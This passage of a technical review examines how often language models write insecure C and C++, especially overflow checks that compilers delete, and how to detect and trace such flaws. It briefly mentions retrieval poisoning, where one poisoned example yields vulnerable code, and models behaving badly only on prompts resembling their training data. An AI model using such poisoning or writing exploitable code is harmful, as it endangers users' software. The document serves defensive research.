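Models write some insecure C and C++ even without fine-tuning on bad examples, so a company that finds unsafe code in its fine-tuned model's output needs to know how much the original model produced. Several teams have measured ordinary models, but they mostly counted flaws of every kind, and the totals depend heavily on the tool used.

### Four checks on the same programs

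In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared C++ programs written by models and by people for the same 851 programming competition problems. They asked each of three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) for three solutions per problem, without mentioning security in the prompt. They then added up to two accepted human solutions per problem from a 2021 dataset, which predates widespread AI coding assistants. The resulting collection, VulBench-CPP, has 7,223 model programs and 1,695 human ones.

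The team ran the public tests that came with the problems, then looked for flaws with two static analysis tools, with sanitizers, and with ESBMC, a bounded model checker. ESBMC searches for any input that would cause an error, but follows each loop for only ten steps.

| Check | Model programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds for model code, relative to human code |
|---|---|---|---|
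| Cppcheck (static analysis) | 38.3% | 45.1% | 0.68 |
| Clang-tidy (static analysis) | 30.4% | 59.2% | – |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 |

The last column accounts for several programs solving the same problem. The cppcheck figure also adjusts for program length, and the sanitizer figure also adjusts for the share of tests passed.

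Model code looked no worse than human code in static analysis, largely because of what the analysis counts. Most cppcheck findings were about code quality, such as a variable that is set but never used. An increase of one standard deviation in code length also multiplied the odds of a warning by about six.

Sanitizers report errors that actually occur when a program runs, and by this measure the models did worse than humans. Signed integer overflow, which the team counted together with invalid bit shifts, occurred in 5.05% of the compiled programs written by models and 0.66% of those written by humans. Reads or writes beyond a block of allocated memory occurred in 2.39% and 0.24%, respectively. Each model's overall rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points between its three sets of solutions, so sampling variation doesn't explain the gap.

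Part of the gap arises because the human solutions had already been accepted in a competition, while the model solutions were first attempts. Only 19% of model programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of human programs. Among the programs that passed, sanitizers flagged a smaller share of model programs (14 of 764, or 1.8%) than human ones (27 of 748, or 3.6%). The model programs that passed may have solved easier problems. Even so, model code may not have twice as many flaws as human code once developers discard the programs that fail their tests.

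ESBMC's opposite result is weak evidence in favour of the models. It reached a verdict on 58.9% of human programs but only 33–39% of each model's programs, so it compared differently selected subsets of the two groups. It also checks inputs that the problem statement rules out. In one of the team's examples, a Gemma program calculates `n - 1`, which overflows if `n` is the lowest possible integer. But the program first creates an array with `n` elements, and for any negative `n` the standard C++ library would raise an error there, before the subtraction.

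The tools also flagged largely different programs. Of the programs that ran at least one test, sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. This makes older vulnerability figures hard to interpret. FormAI-v2, a 2025 dataset of 331,000 C programs from nine models, used ESBMC alone and labelled at least 62.1% of them vulnerable. It had no human code for comparison, and Mahmud and colleagues' results suggest that the rate for human code might have been about the same.

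None of these figures measures how often compilers delete security checks. Competition problems guarantee that inputs stay within stated limits, so there is little reason to check for overflow. A typical overflow in this collection is an `int` counter that exceeds its maximum after two billion iterations, which is likely to give a wrong answer with or without optimisation.

### Overflow in memory allocation

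*Broken by Default*, the source of the 87% vulnerability rate for integer arithmetic mentioned earlier, gave seven models 500 prompts each about security-sensitive code. The analysis tool COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 outputs, which were in C, C++ and Python. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. After integer arithmetic, the highest rates were for memory allocation (67%), input handling (56%), authentication (44%) and cryptography (25%). The founders of Cobalt AI, which makes COBALT, wrote the study, so they have a commercial interest in its conclusion that other tools are not enough. They did not test any human-written code.

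For 1,055 of the outputs, the study claims a mathematical proof that the flaw is exploitable. This is a typical flagged line:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

It requests memory for `n` integers of four bytes each. COBALT treats `n` and the product as unsigned 32-bit numbers and uses a solver to find a value of `n` that makes the product smaller than `n`. One such value is 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. Multiplying it by four gives 4,294,967,300, which is 4 more than 2³², so a 32-bit result wraps around to 4. The program would receive space for one integer and might then write more than a billion integers there.

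On a 64-bit machine, which includes nearly all current PCs and servers, this does not happen. There `sizeof` gives a 64-bit number, so C does the multiplication in 64 bits and the program requests about 4.3 GB. The request may fail, but the program won't receive a block that is too small. A dangerously small result would need an `n` of at least 2⁶², which a 32-bit variable cannot hold. (A negative `n` becomes an enormous request, which fails.)

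COBALT's calculation is right for 32-bit processors, which are common in embedded devices. Similar flaws can also occur on 64-bit machines, for example if `n` is a 64-bit number, or if the program multiplies two `int` values before converting the result. The study does not separate these cases. Its proofs cover only the multiplication and don't show that an attacker can make `n` large enough.

The founders ran seven hand-picked examples, and six failed as predicted. Two of them wrote outside their allocated memory, so some of the flaws are real. In another, the sanitizer stopped the program because it requested too much memory, not because it received too little. This sample is too small and selective to confirm the flaws predicted in the other thousand examples.

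Even where the flaw in the line above is real, it depends on the word size of the target machine, not on the compiler. The multiplication is unsigned, so a compiler can't assume that it never wraps around. The 67% and 87% rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models write checks that compilers remove during optimisation.

### Other tools and self-review

The founders also ran other tools on an earlier set of 250 outputs from five models. COBALT had flagged 162 of them and reported a proof for 90. Six widely used tools together flagged 2 of those 90, only because the same code also used an unsafe string function, and CodeQL flagged none.

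The founders conclude that existing tools miss a serious type of flaw. This may be true for 32-bit devices, but on a 64-bit machine the tools would often be right to report nothing. The founders also attribute CodeQL's misses in both languages to overflow in memory allocation, although 22 of the 90 outputs compared are Python programs, and ordinary Python integers do not overflow.

The founders also returned 89 of the 90 outputs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable (78.7%), and the results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. This is further evidence that models often detect flaws in their own code. But the founders report no results for safe code, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Some of the 19 misses may also have been correct answers, if the model assumed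 a 64-bit machine.

Explicit instructions to write secure code reduced the share of flagged outputs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of 10 outputs out of 250. The rate for memory allocation was essentially unchanged, which is less surprising if many of those flaws exist only on 32-bit machines.

### Flawed and repaired examples in the prompt

A coding assistant reads existing code whenever it is used, so it could pick up flaws from that code without any fine-tuning. *SoK* tested this with 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. Six models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were shown one version or the other and asked to write a function that solved a different problem in the same style.

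The models reproduced the vulnerability at a baseline rate of 45%. Showing them the vulnerable version raised this rate by 1.0 to 5.5%, depending on the model, but the increase was not statistically significant. Prompts that asked for closer or looser imitation gave similar results. The researchers concluded that models do not learn vulnerabilities from a single example in the prompt.

That conclusion may be too strong. For the average model, 47.8 of the 200 functions led to a vulnerability only when the model saw the flawed version, and 31.2 only when it saw the repaired one. The difference of about 17 functions, or 8 percentage points, is hard to reconcile with the reported range and is in the direction that copying would produce. A language model detected the vulnerabilities, and models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 out of 1 on this kind of task in the same paper. If the detector made random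 errors at a similar rate, those errors would have hidden part of any real effect.

Good examples in the prompt do not seem to help much either. Mahmud and colleagues repeated 100 of their tasks with two clean programs written by humans in the prompt. The share of programs with sanitizer errors fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, but the drop could easily be chance, because the test was large enough to detect only a reduction of about half or more.

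For a company investigating its fine-tuned model, the 45% baseline matters more than the small difference. If a model reproduces a type of flaw nearly half the time after being given the repaired code, that flaw in its output is poor evidence that the fine-tuning data caused it.

### A request to erase a password

*LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tested a compiler-dependent idiom, but on a very small scale. The study gave ten models 84 prompts, each based on one or more weakness types in the CWE list. One prompt came from CWE-14, the entry for compilers that remove code meant to clear a buffer. The prompt asked for a C program that stores a password and clears it after use, the same situation as the deleted `memset` in the Linux random number generator.

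Each model answered every prompt twice, once as a "helpful assistant" and once after being told it was good at writing secure code. CodeQL reported one instance of CWE-14 in each of 4 of the 20 resulting sets of programs, and two of those four sets came from models that had been told they were good at writing secure code.

If each set contained one relevant program, the rate is 20%, but with 20 programs the true figure could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. CodeQL could examine only programs that compiled, so it may have missed some cases. A program that produced no warning may not have erased the password, because the model might have left out that step. The researchers did not check whether an optimising compiler removed the code that CodeQL flagged.

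This test would be easy to repeat with a current model. If the rate is near 20%, about 700 programs would give an estimate to within three percentage points. Researchers could build each program with and without optimisation and check whether the overwrite remains. They should also ask the model for a login program without mentioning the buffer. Many models might then never try to erase the password, which would be an ordinary flaw that no compiler setting could fix.

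Most of CodeQL's other findings in the study were much more mundane, with unchecked return values and buffer-handling errors among the most common. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) reports a similar pattern with three small models on 5,000 C tasks. CodeQL found security problems in 28–49% of the outputs, and common ones included reading input without checking whether the read succeeded. Compilers do not cause these problems, so a high overall rate of insecure code doesn't imply a high rate of compiler-dependent idioms.

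### Results for newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models now available. Shahid and colleagues used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Mahmud and colleagues explicitly make no claim about frontier models. *Broken by Default* included Claude Haiku 4.5 but left larger models for later work, though it predicts that its main findings will apply to them. In its results, vulnerability rates did not consistently fall in newer models. GPT-4.1 had a lower rate than GPT-4o (54.0% against 62.4%), but Llama 4 Scout had a slightly higher one than Llama 3.3 (60.6% against 58.4%).

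*The Reliability Gap* (Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi, 2026) examined 1,195 C programs from four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, which it calls 2026 frontier models. Most of the programs compiled, but runtime checks often found that they leaked memory or got stuck. These reliability problems do not depend on the optimisation level.

Older studies are even less useful for judging current models. For example, *Lost at C* (2023) examined C code that 58 students wrote with help from OpenAI's Codex, so its results reflect both the students and a model now several generations old.

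Current models may write far fewer unsafe overflow checks, but their skill at finding undefined behaviour on request doesn't guarantee that they do. Results for smaller open models are still relevant because these models are the easiest for a company to fine-tune on its own code.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) that AI coding tools introduced, to find out which flaws end up in released software. Laboratory studies don't show this. By 24 March 2026 the project had scanned 46,831 security advisories and listed 78 such vulnerabilities since May 2025, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Monthly counts rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

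Vibe Security Radar starts with the code change that fixed a vulnerability and works back to the change that introduced it. It then looks for traces of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, and uses a language model to check whether that change caused the problem. It can't detect tools that leave no trace, and it needs a public fix to work from, which only 24% of the scanned advisories had.

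The 78 cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often AI-written code is vulnerable. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, described an earlier total of 74 as a lower bound. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories. The monthly rise could reflect worse code, greater use of AI tools, or more tools signing their work.

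Judging by their descriptions, none of the ten most recent cases listed on 24 March involves a check removed by a compiler. Nine are in TypeScript, JavaScript or Go. The only C or C++ case, CVE-2026-3503, is in the cryptographic library wolfCrypt, where an attacker with physical access to a device could expose keys by causing brief hardware faults. Compilers can weaken defences against such attacks by removing repeated checks as redundant, but the entry does not mention this.

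The tracker might miss any compiler-dependent vulnerabilities that AI tools introduce. Like the bug collections described earlier, it includes only problems that somebody has noticed. And if developers fix a miscompilation in the compiler, the application may have no faulty line to trace.

Existing vulnerability labels may not help much either. Shahid and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database in October 2024 and found no CVEs under CWE-14. But their search also returned none for path traversal, a common flaw, so it clearly missed some entries.

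### Optimised builds and training data

The most useful measurement for compiler-dependent idioms would be how often a program is secure without optimisation and vulnerable with it, but none of these studies reports it. Mahmud and colleagues came close by compiling each program at `-O2` for the ordinary tests and at `-O1` for the sanitizers, but they did not compare uninstrumented builds of the same program at different optimisation levels.

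The programs are public, so anyone could take the 4,962 that ran tests, rebuild them at `-O0` and `-O2`, and compare the outputs. This would take little effort, but it would probably reveal few deleted checks, because competition programs seldom contain checks and the tests seldom use values near the limits. Prompts that ask for input validation, combined with extreme test values, would give a much better estimate.

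The studies also can't connect a flaw to particular training data. *Broken by Default* plausibly attributes missing overflow guards to the C code on the internet, but it did not examine any training data. Mahmud and colleagues note that the competition problems and human solutions may have been in their models' training data, but they do not attribute the gap between model and human code to this.

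A model might write an unsafe overflow check because it copied one from an old driver or because it treated a signed variable as unsigned. The code looks the same in both cases. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would show whether the dataset changed how often it writes such checks, but not which examples were responsible.

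## Finding the flaw in the compiled program

Somebody has to notice an unsafe overflow check before a company can trace it to its fine-tuning data. Suppose a model has written `if (x + 10 < x) abort();` in a file parser, and the compiler has deleted it from the release build. The table shows which methods could find the problem and how they would perform on two flaws described earlier, the `memset` that should have erased a secret and the `sudo` backdoor that relied on a compiler bug.

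| Method | Deleted overflow check | Deleted `memset` | Miscompiled `sudo` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | If the reviewer knows the rule and the type of `x` | If the reviewer knows the rule | No, because the source is correct |
| Compiler warnings | Sometimes | Usually not | No |
| Static analysis | With a tool designed for it | With a tool designed for it | No |
| Undefined-behaviour sanitizer | If a test makes the addition overflow | No | No |
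| Bounded model checking | If the analysis finishes | No | No |
| Differential testing | If a test uses a critical value and one build keeps the check | No, because the output is the same | If a test tries an unapproved user |
| Translation validation | No, because the deletion is lawful | No, for the same reason | If it covers the faulty compilation step |
| Several builds running side by side | If one build keeps the check | No | Yes |

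### Reading and analysing the source

A reviewer who knows that signed overflow is undefined can reject the line on sight if they have seen the declaration of `x`. Many programmers don't know the rule. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 62 C programmers, 90.3% knew about undefined behaviour, but only 48.4% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 41.9% knew that this can create security bugs. The team recruited partly from compiler communities, so these figures may be too high for programmers in general. Of the 23 who had run into such a bug, over half had at some point spent more than two hours on one or failed to solve it.

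A checklist of the kinds of undefined behaviour that compilers use for optimisation could help, and it might be fairly short. In *Prevention of vulnerabilities arising from optimization of code with Undefined Behavior*, Baev, Skvortsov and colleagues (2021) wrote test code for all 203 kinds listed in the 2011 C standard. They found that GCC and Clang used 17 of them for optimisation and could plausibly use another nine. The list would need updating as compilers change.

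A compiler can't always warn the programmer when it deletes a check, because the part that issues warnings often has less information than the optimiser. *Don't Look UB* (Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2023) notes that Clang's optimiser can copy one function into another and analyse the result, while its warning system cannot. If the addition and the comparison are in different functions, the optimiser may delete the check without warning.

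Most static analysers don't model a particular compiler, and one that flagged every addition that might overflow would produce too many reports to be useful. STACK avoids this by looking for code that a compiler could remove, so it is well suited to the opening example. But Baev and colleagues point out that compilers may start to exploit kinds of undefined behaviour that STACK doesn't check for.

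A bounded model checker treats `x` as an unknown 32-bit number and uses a solver to look for a value that makes `x + 10` too large. It would quickly find one of the ten critical values, such as 2,147,483,638. It might report an overflow that cannot happen because a caller in another file never passes a number above 100. It may also fail to reach a verdict, as ESBMC often did on model-written programs.

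### Running the program with a sanitizer

Compilers offer an undefined-behaviour sanitizer (UBSan) that adds a test to each risky operation. In the opening example, the program would add 10 to `x`, test whether the result fits, and report the line if it does not. One run with `x` at its maximum is enough to trigger the report. If `x` is unsigned, UBSan normally reports nothing, correctly, because the check in the example is then safe.

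A developer could easily misread the report, since the line that overflows is the one meant to detect overflow. The report can also be hard to find among other warnings. When Ruohonen and Sierszecki rebuilt a Linux desktop with UBSan, just logging in produced more than 500 distinct warnings.

UBSan can also make an unsafe program look safe. According to Baev and colleagues, the added tests prevent the compiler from deleting checks on the basis of undefined behaviour. UBSan can let a program continue after an overflow, and the number then wraps around and the programmer's check works as intended. A tester who watched the program but didn't read the sanitizer's log would wrongly conclude that the release build was protected too.

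Optimisation can stop a sanitizer from reporting an error. Isemann and colleagues spent about 100,000 hours of processor time generating random programs that contained errors, and looked for cases where a sanitizer reported the error at `-O0` but not in the optimised build. They found 17 optimisations in Clang 14 that caused this, and five in GCC 12.1. Fourteen of the Clang optimisations affected only AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses, and two affected only MemorySanitizer, which detects the use of uninitialised memory. The remaining one affected both of these and UBSan.

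The difference comes mostly from when Clang inserts the tests. It inserts UBSan's tests before optimisation, and the optimiser rarely changes them. It inserts the other two sanitizers' tests after most optimisation has finished, when the optimiser may already have deleted the faulty operation. For example, if a program writes five bytes into a four-byte variable, LLVM can shorten the write to four bytes, and AddressSanitizer then finds no overflow.

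The optimiser can delete UBSan's tests too. A programmer can mark a function as "pure", which promises that it only computes a result and has no side effects. Stopping the program with an error report is a side effect, so the optimiser may assume that the report never happens and delete the test.

A deleted report may hide an error that is harmless in the current build but exploitable with another compiler or optimisation level, or it may hide a serious vulnerability in the current build. Isemann and colleagues wrote a small login program with three memory errors based on ones in real software. The sanitizers reported the errors at `-O0` but reported nothing at `-O2`, where the program accepted any password.

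The team then searched widely used programs for errors hidden in this way and found 19 new ones. Modifying Clang so that it no longer removed the reports prevented the problem with fairly little extra slowdown. Programs with AddressSanitizer took 95% longer to run than without it, compared with 91% longer before the change.

Sanitizers can also contain bugs. *UBfuzz* (Li and Su, 2024) looks for these by inserting undefined behaviour into valid programs and comparing the reports of several sanitizers. If the reports differ, the cause may be a sanitizer bug or just an optimisation that removed the error.

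### How many bugs the compiler's protections stop

Xu and colleagues tested eight compiler settings on the bugs they had reproduced, using GCC 12.0.1 and Clang 14.0.0, both from 2022. They counted a setting as effective if it prevented the bug or reported it during compilation or at run time. They measured the slowdown relative to `-O3` on SPEC CPU 2006, a standard set of test programs.

| Setting | GCC: undefined-behaviour bugs | GCC: all bugs | GCC: slowdown | Clang: undefined-behaviour bugs | Clang: all bugs | Clang: slowdown |
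|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-O3` | 10.0% | 9.7% | 0% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 0% |
| `-O2` | 10.0% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| `-O1` | 30.0% | 25.8% | 21.4% | 26.7% | 16.0% | 3.7% |
| `-O0` | 78.9% | 67.7% | 211.4% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 170.0% |
| `-O3`, fewer assumptions about undefined behaviour | 53.3% | – | 17.7% | 55.0% | – | 7.2% |
| `-O3`, larger set of restrictions | 75.0% | 61.3% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 8.1% |
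| `-O3` with UBSan | 30.0% | – | 186.8% | 33.3% | – | 227.7% |
| `-O3` with extra warnings (`-Wall`) | 20.0% | – | – | 26.7% | – | – |

Disabling optimisation was the most effective setting, but it made programs take about three times as long to run. It did not stop every bug, even though the team's definition requires the code to be secure without optimisation. One reason may be that `-O0` still lets the compiler rewrite some code. Baev and colleagues report that GCC can delete a check like `x + 100 < x` even at `-O0`, although Wang and colleagues found in 2013 that it did so only at `-O2` and above.

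UBSan's result is surprisingly poor, and even 30% may flatter it. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the success of plain `-O3` to compiler warnings, which should also have appeared in the UBSan builds. The percentages fit totals of 20 undefined-behaviour bugs for GCC and 15 for Clang. On that reading, UBSan raised the number stopped from two to six with GCC, and from four to five with Clang. (The same totals suggest that the paper swapped the 53.3% and 55.0% in the row on fewer assumptions.)

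With so few bugs, each one changes the result by five to seven percentage points. The experiment also counted each type of bug once, however common it is in practice. UBSan does not detect some rarer kinds of undefined behaviour, such as two threads changing the same data at once, but it covers signed overflow and null pointers. It would therefore probably catch more than 30% of the unsafe checks in ordinary code, as long as the tests included the right inputs.

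Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with newer compilers. *CISB-Bench*, the collection by Pradhan and colleagues, would be a good starting point. It contains 280 security bugs, 28 of which involve a lost run-time protection, and 149 programs that look similar but did not meet the team's criteria. In 86 of those 149, the compiler's change was harmless. A detector that flagged every program would be right 65% of the time, so anyone using the collection should report false alarms separately. Many of the programs are also closely related, since 88 bug reports account for 234 of the 429. Splitting programs from the same report between training and test data would inflate a detector's results.

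### Comparing builds of the same program

If one build keeps the overflow check and another does not, differential testing with an input of 2,147,483,647 reveals the problem immediately. Random inputs are much less useful because an hour of testing at 1,000 values per second has less than a 1% chance of including any of the ten critical values.

The choice of builds also matters. If GCC deletes the check at `-O0` as well as at `-O2`, both builds behave the same way and the test misses the flaw. It would be better to compare the normal release build with one compiled with `-fwrapv`, which preserves the check. For an unsigned `x`, those two builds would behave the same way, so the test would correctly report no problem.

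Oh and Kim combined differential testing with fuzzing in a tool called CISBFuzz, which they ran on LLVM 18:

1. They started with 34 small programs that contained security-sensitive code, such as overflow checks, in LLVM's intermediate representation.
2. The tool made ten altered copies, or mutants, of each program, 340 in total. It replaced a value, changed an arithmetic operation, reordered instructions, or changed the number of bits in an integer.
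3. It compiled each mutant at `-O0` and ran it with 0, 1, −1, and the largest and smallest `int`. It discarded 110 mutants that failed to compile, crashed or hung.
4. It compiled the other 230 at `-O2` and tested each for an hour with AFL++, a fuzzer that favours inputs that reach new parts of a program.
5. It reported any mutant that behaved differently at `-O2` and `-O0`.
6. To find the cause, it recompiled the mutant with individual optimisation steps, then with progressively more of them.

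The tool found 23 bugs. A single run of the program revealed 19 of them, and the other four appeared only during fuzzing.

CISBFuzz changes the compiler's internal form of a program, and Oh and Kim acknowledge that a compiler may never produce some of these changed forms from real source code. Its results therefore do not mean that LLVM 18 creates 23 new vulnerabilities in ordinary C code. In their main example, the original program printed "ok" if `a + 10 > a`. The mutation replaced the first `a` with LLVM's placeholder for an uninitialised value. The optimiser could then choose any result for the comparison, and it chose false.

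The equivalent C program would use a variable before giving it a value, which is already a bug in the source. The optimised program never reached the code behind the check, so a login check of this kind would have refused everyone, although the paper calls the result a security bypass. LLVM's developers closed all 23 reports because they considered the behaviour intended.

The third step would also mishandle the opening example. At `-O0`, the largest `int` makes the check call `abort`, which fuzzers normally count as a crash, so CISBFuzz would discard the program because its check worked.

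Testers could skip the mutations for code written by a model and compare builds of the source directly. They should start with values near each type's limits and treat a deliberate call to `abort` as a normal result. AFL++ may have trouble finding the critical values by itself if it runs only the optimised build. That build lacks the deleted branch, so AFL++ cannot count reaching it as progress.

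### Checking the translation

Translation validation tests whether the compiler preserved the meaning of a particular program. Alive2, a tool for LLVM, compares the intermediate representation before and after optimisation. Roughly, it applies the condition described at the start, that the two versions must agree on every input for which the original is defined. Deleting the overflow check meets this condition, so Alive2 should approve the deletion. If the programmer had used `-fwrapv`, the original would be defined for every input and would call `abort` for the ten critical values, so Alive2 should reject the deletion as an error.

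The method is more useful for miscompilations, where the compiler breaks this condition. Popescu and Lopes found their two LLVM errors while using an extended version of Alive2. They note that the tool examines one function at a time, follows loops for only a limited number of steps, and may run out of time on large functions. Since it compares intermediate representations, it also misses errors that occur when the compiler later generates machine code.

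Another option is to run several builds at once and stop the program if they disagree. Cadar, Pina and Regehr did this for the `sudo` backdoor in *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, using a system called Varan. One build is the leader, and Varan records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. The other builds, the followers, receive the recorded results instead of repeating each action. For `sudo`, Varan made the leader wait for the follower before starting a program as administrator.

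The team ran a backdoored build from Clang 3.3 alongside a build from GCC 4.8.4. When an unapproved user asked to read the system's password file, the Clang build tried to carry out the command, while the GCC build tried to print a refusal. Varan stopped both, regardless of which was leading. Unlike testing, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the dangerous input in advance, because the attacker supplies it. It uses extra processor cores, which matters little for a short task like `sudo` but could be a problem on a busy server.

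Cadar and colleagues assume that the same bug does not affect every compiler. That assumption is reasonable for most miscompilations but not for the opening example, because GCC and Clang both delete the check and the two builds would behave the same way. Including a build with `-fwrapv` would help. Using several compilers is not new. The Boeing 777 runs one version of its flight software, compiled by three different compilers, on three types of processor.

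### The cost of restricting the compiler

Companies that cannot find every unsafe check can tell the compiler to keep them. For signed overflow, `-fwrapv` is enough. The best evidence on how much this slows programs is the study by Popescu and Lopes, which found little overall performance benefit from exploiting undefined behaviour. Using LLVM 16, they ran 129 performance tests on ARM, Intel and AMD processors. They switched off the compiler's uses of undefined behaviour one at a time and then all together, and treated changes under 2% as noise.

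The largest loss they analysed was 13%, in a library for reading data files. It came from assumptions about C++ objects, not integers, and disappeared when they let the compiler optimise across source files. They examined 12 notable changes in detail and judged that ordinary compiler improvements could recover all but two of the losses, which were 3% and 4%. Some programs became faster, in one case by 7%, because a small change in program size happened to move an important loop to a better position in memory.

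Arithmetic restrictions slow some programs. Together, the three that Popescu and Lopes tested slowed a video encoder in nearly every configuration. The slowdown may be larger with GCC than with Clang. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the setting closest to these restrictions reduced performance by 17.7% with GCC and 7.2% with Clang. That experiment used older test programs and a different group of options, so it doesn't contradict Popescu and Lopes's later study. Companies would need to measure the effect on their own software.

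Existing compiler options do not cover every case. Baev and colleagues describe a Linux file-system function that calculated `1 << n`, which shifts 1 left by `n` bits, and checked that the result was not zero before dividing by it. Shifting a 32-bit number by 32 or more is undefined, so Clang assumed that the result could not be zero and deleted the check. In 2021, neither GCC nor Clang had an option to prevent this. Popescu and Lopes later added one to their modified LLVM, and the only notable performance loss they attributed to it was 2.1%, in a compression program.

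Baev and colleagues built a safer compiler based on GCC 9.3.0 that handles such shifts and also preserves writes like the `memset` that erases a secret. Their five test programs took 1% to 19% longer with it than with ordinary GCC, although general hardening options caused part of the slowdown. Compatibility was a bigger obstacle, since even at its mildest setting the compiler had problems with 28 of the 100 packages in a small Linux distribution.

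A company could also leave the sanitizer's tests in the released program so that it stops when an overflow occurs, but at present these tests often make the program too slow. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) proposes removing only the tests that an analysis proves can never fail. For example, if earlier code guarantees that `x` is below 100, the program does not need to test `x + 10` for overflow. This would reduce the slowdown without reducing the protection.

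### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification can cover all inputs, while tests cover only some. Developers state a property the program should have, then write a proof that a computer can check.

In the opening example, the useful property to prove is that the program never reaches undefined behaviour. The proof would fail if an attacker could choose any value of `x`, and the failure would expose the unsafe addition. If other code kept `x` below the limit, the proof would succeed. The compiler might still delete the check, but this would be harmless because the check would never be needed.

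Whether a proof rules out the unsafe check depends on the exact property proved. Suppose developers prove only that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Signed overflow is not itself a memory error, so a proof of this kind would rule out the unsafe check only if it also excluded overflow or accounted for what the optimiser might do. It also would not cover larger inputs.

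Even a complete proof that the source has no undefined behaviour would not protect a secret that `memset` should have erased, because the compiler can delete that call without relying on undefined behaviour. The proof would not rule out a miscompilation either. The `sudo` backdoor passed a formal check of its source, and the timing leaks in HACL* appeared after its developers had verified the source.

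Researchers have built compilers that preserve particular security properties, such as constant running time, but Xu and colleagues note that adoption has been limited because these compilers produce slow programs and are complicated to use. A proof about the machine code could cover compiler-dependent vulnerabilities if it included the right properties. But it would apply to only one build, so the developers would have to check it again after every compiler upgrade.

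## Finding the cause in the model and its training data

A company that discovers that its fine-tuned model wrote an overflow check the compiler deletes still doesn't know why the model wrote it. The model may have written such checks before fine-tuning. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the nine models behind the FormAI-v2 programs made broadly the same coding errors, probably because they learned from similar data. The flaw may also have come from code in the prompt. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment in which one poisoned sample in the collection a model retrieved examples from led to vulnerabilities in 48% of the generated code.

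Researchers sometimes infer a link to training data without testing it. *Bridging Generation and Training* describes a study that measured poorly structured code in models' output and suggested that training on uncurated public code explained it. This explanation may be right, but the study measured only the output.

### Training on two versions of the same data

To find out whether its unsafe checks are to blame, a company could adapt the experiment proposed earlier to its own dataset:

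1. Copy the fine-tuning dataset and rewrite every unsafe check in the copy in the safe form. Keep everything else the same in both versions, including the line that loads `limits.h`, which the safe form needs.
2. Fine-tune the same base model on each version, with the same settings.
3. Give both models tasks that appear in neither dataset and that require a program to validate a number.
4. Build each program at `-O0` and `-O2`, and run both builds with values at and just below the limits of the type.
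5. Count the programs that stop a dangerous value at `-O0` but let it through at `-O2`.

A further build with `-fwrapv` would catch checks that the compiler deletes even at `-O0`.

The number of tasks depends on how large a difference the company wants to detect. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, each model needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

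tasks. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 6%, the top of the fraction is about 0.601 and the bottom is 0.0016, so each model needs 376 tasks.

These must be 376 different tasks, because programs written for the same task tend to resemble each other. If the company instead asks for ten programs per task, and results for the same task have a correlation of 0.3, those ten programs provide only as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones. The company would then need about 1,390 programs per model, from roughly 140 tasks.

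Two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, and adding more tasks does not remove this variation. Four runs on each version of the dataset would be a reasonable minimum. If the data made no difference, all four runs on one version would have higher rates than all four on the other about 3% of the time, because this happens in only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four.

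Some of the tasks should resemble the training data, for example by asking for a change to an old driver in the company's own coding style. The work on conditional misalignment showed that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on ones that resemble its training data. Testing the two kinds of prompt separately raises the chance of a false positive. Using a stricter 2.5% significance level for each test would compensate, but would raise the requirement to about 455 tasks of each kind.

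The company should also test the base model. If its rate is 4% and the two fine-tuned models have rates of 2% and 6%, half of the difference between the fine-tuned models comes from the safe checks lowering the rate.

Even a clear result gives only a probability that the unsafe data caused the flaw in any single program. If the data raised the rate of flawed programs from 2% to 6% and did not also prevent some flaws, it caused about two-thirds of the flawed programs. The other third would have been flawed anyway, and nothing in the code distinguishes the two groups.

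### Scanning a model from outside

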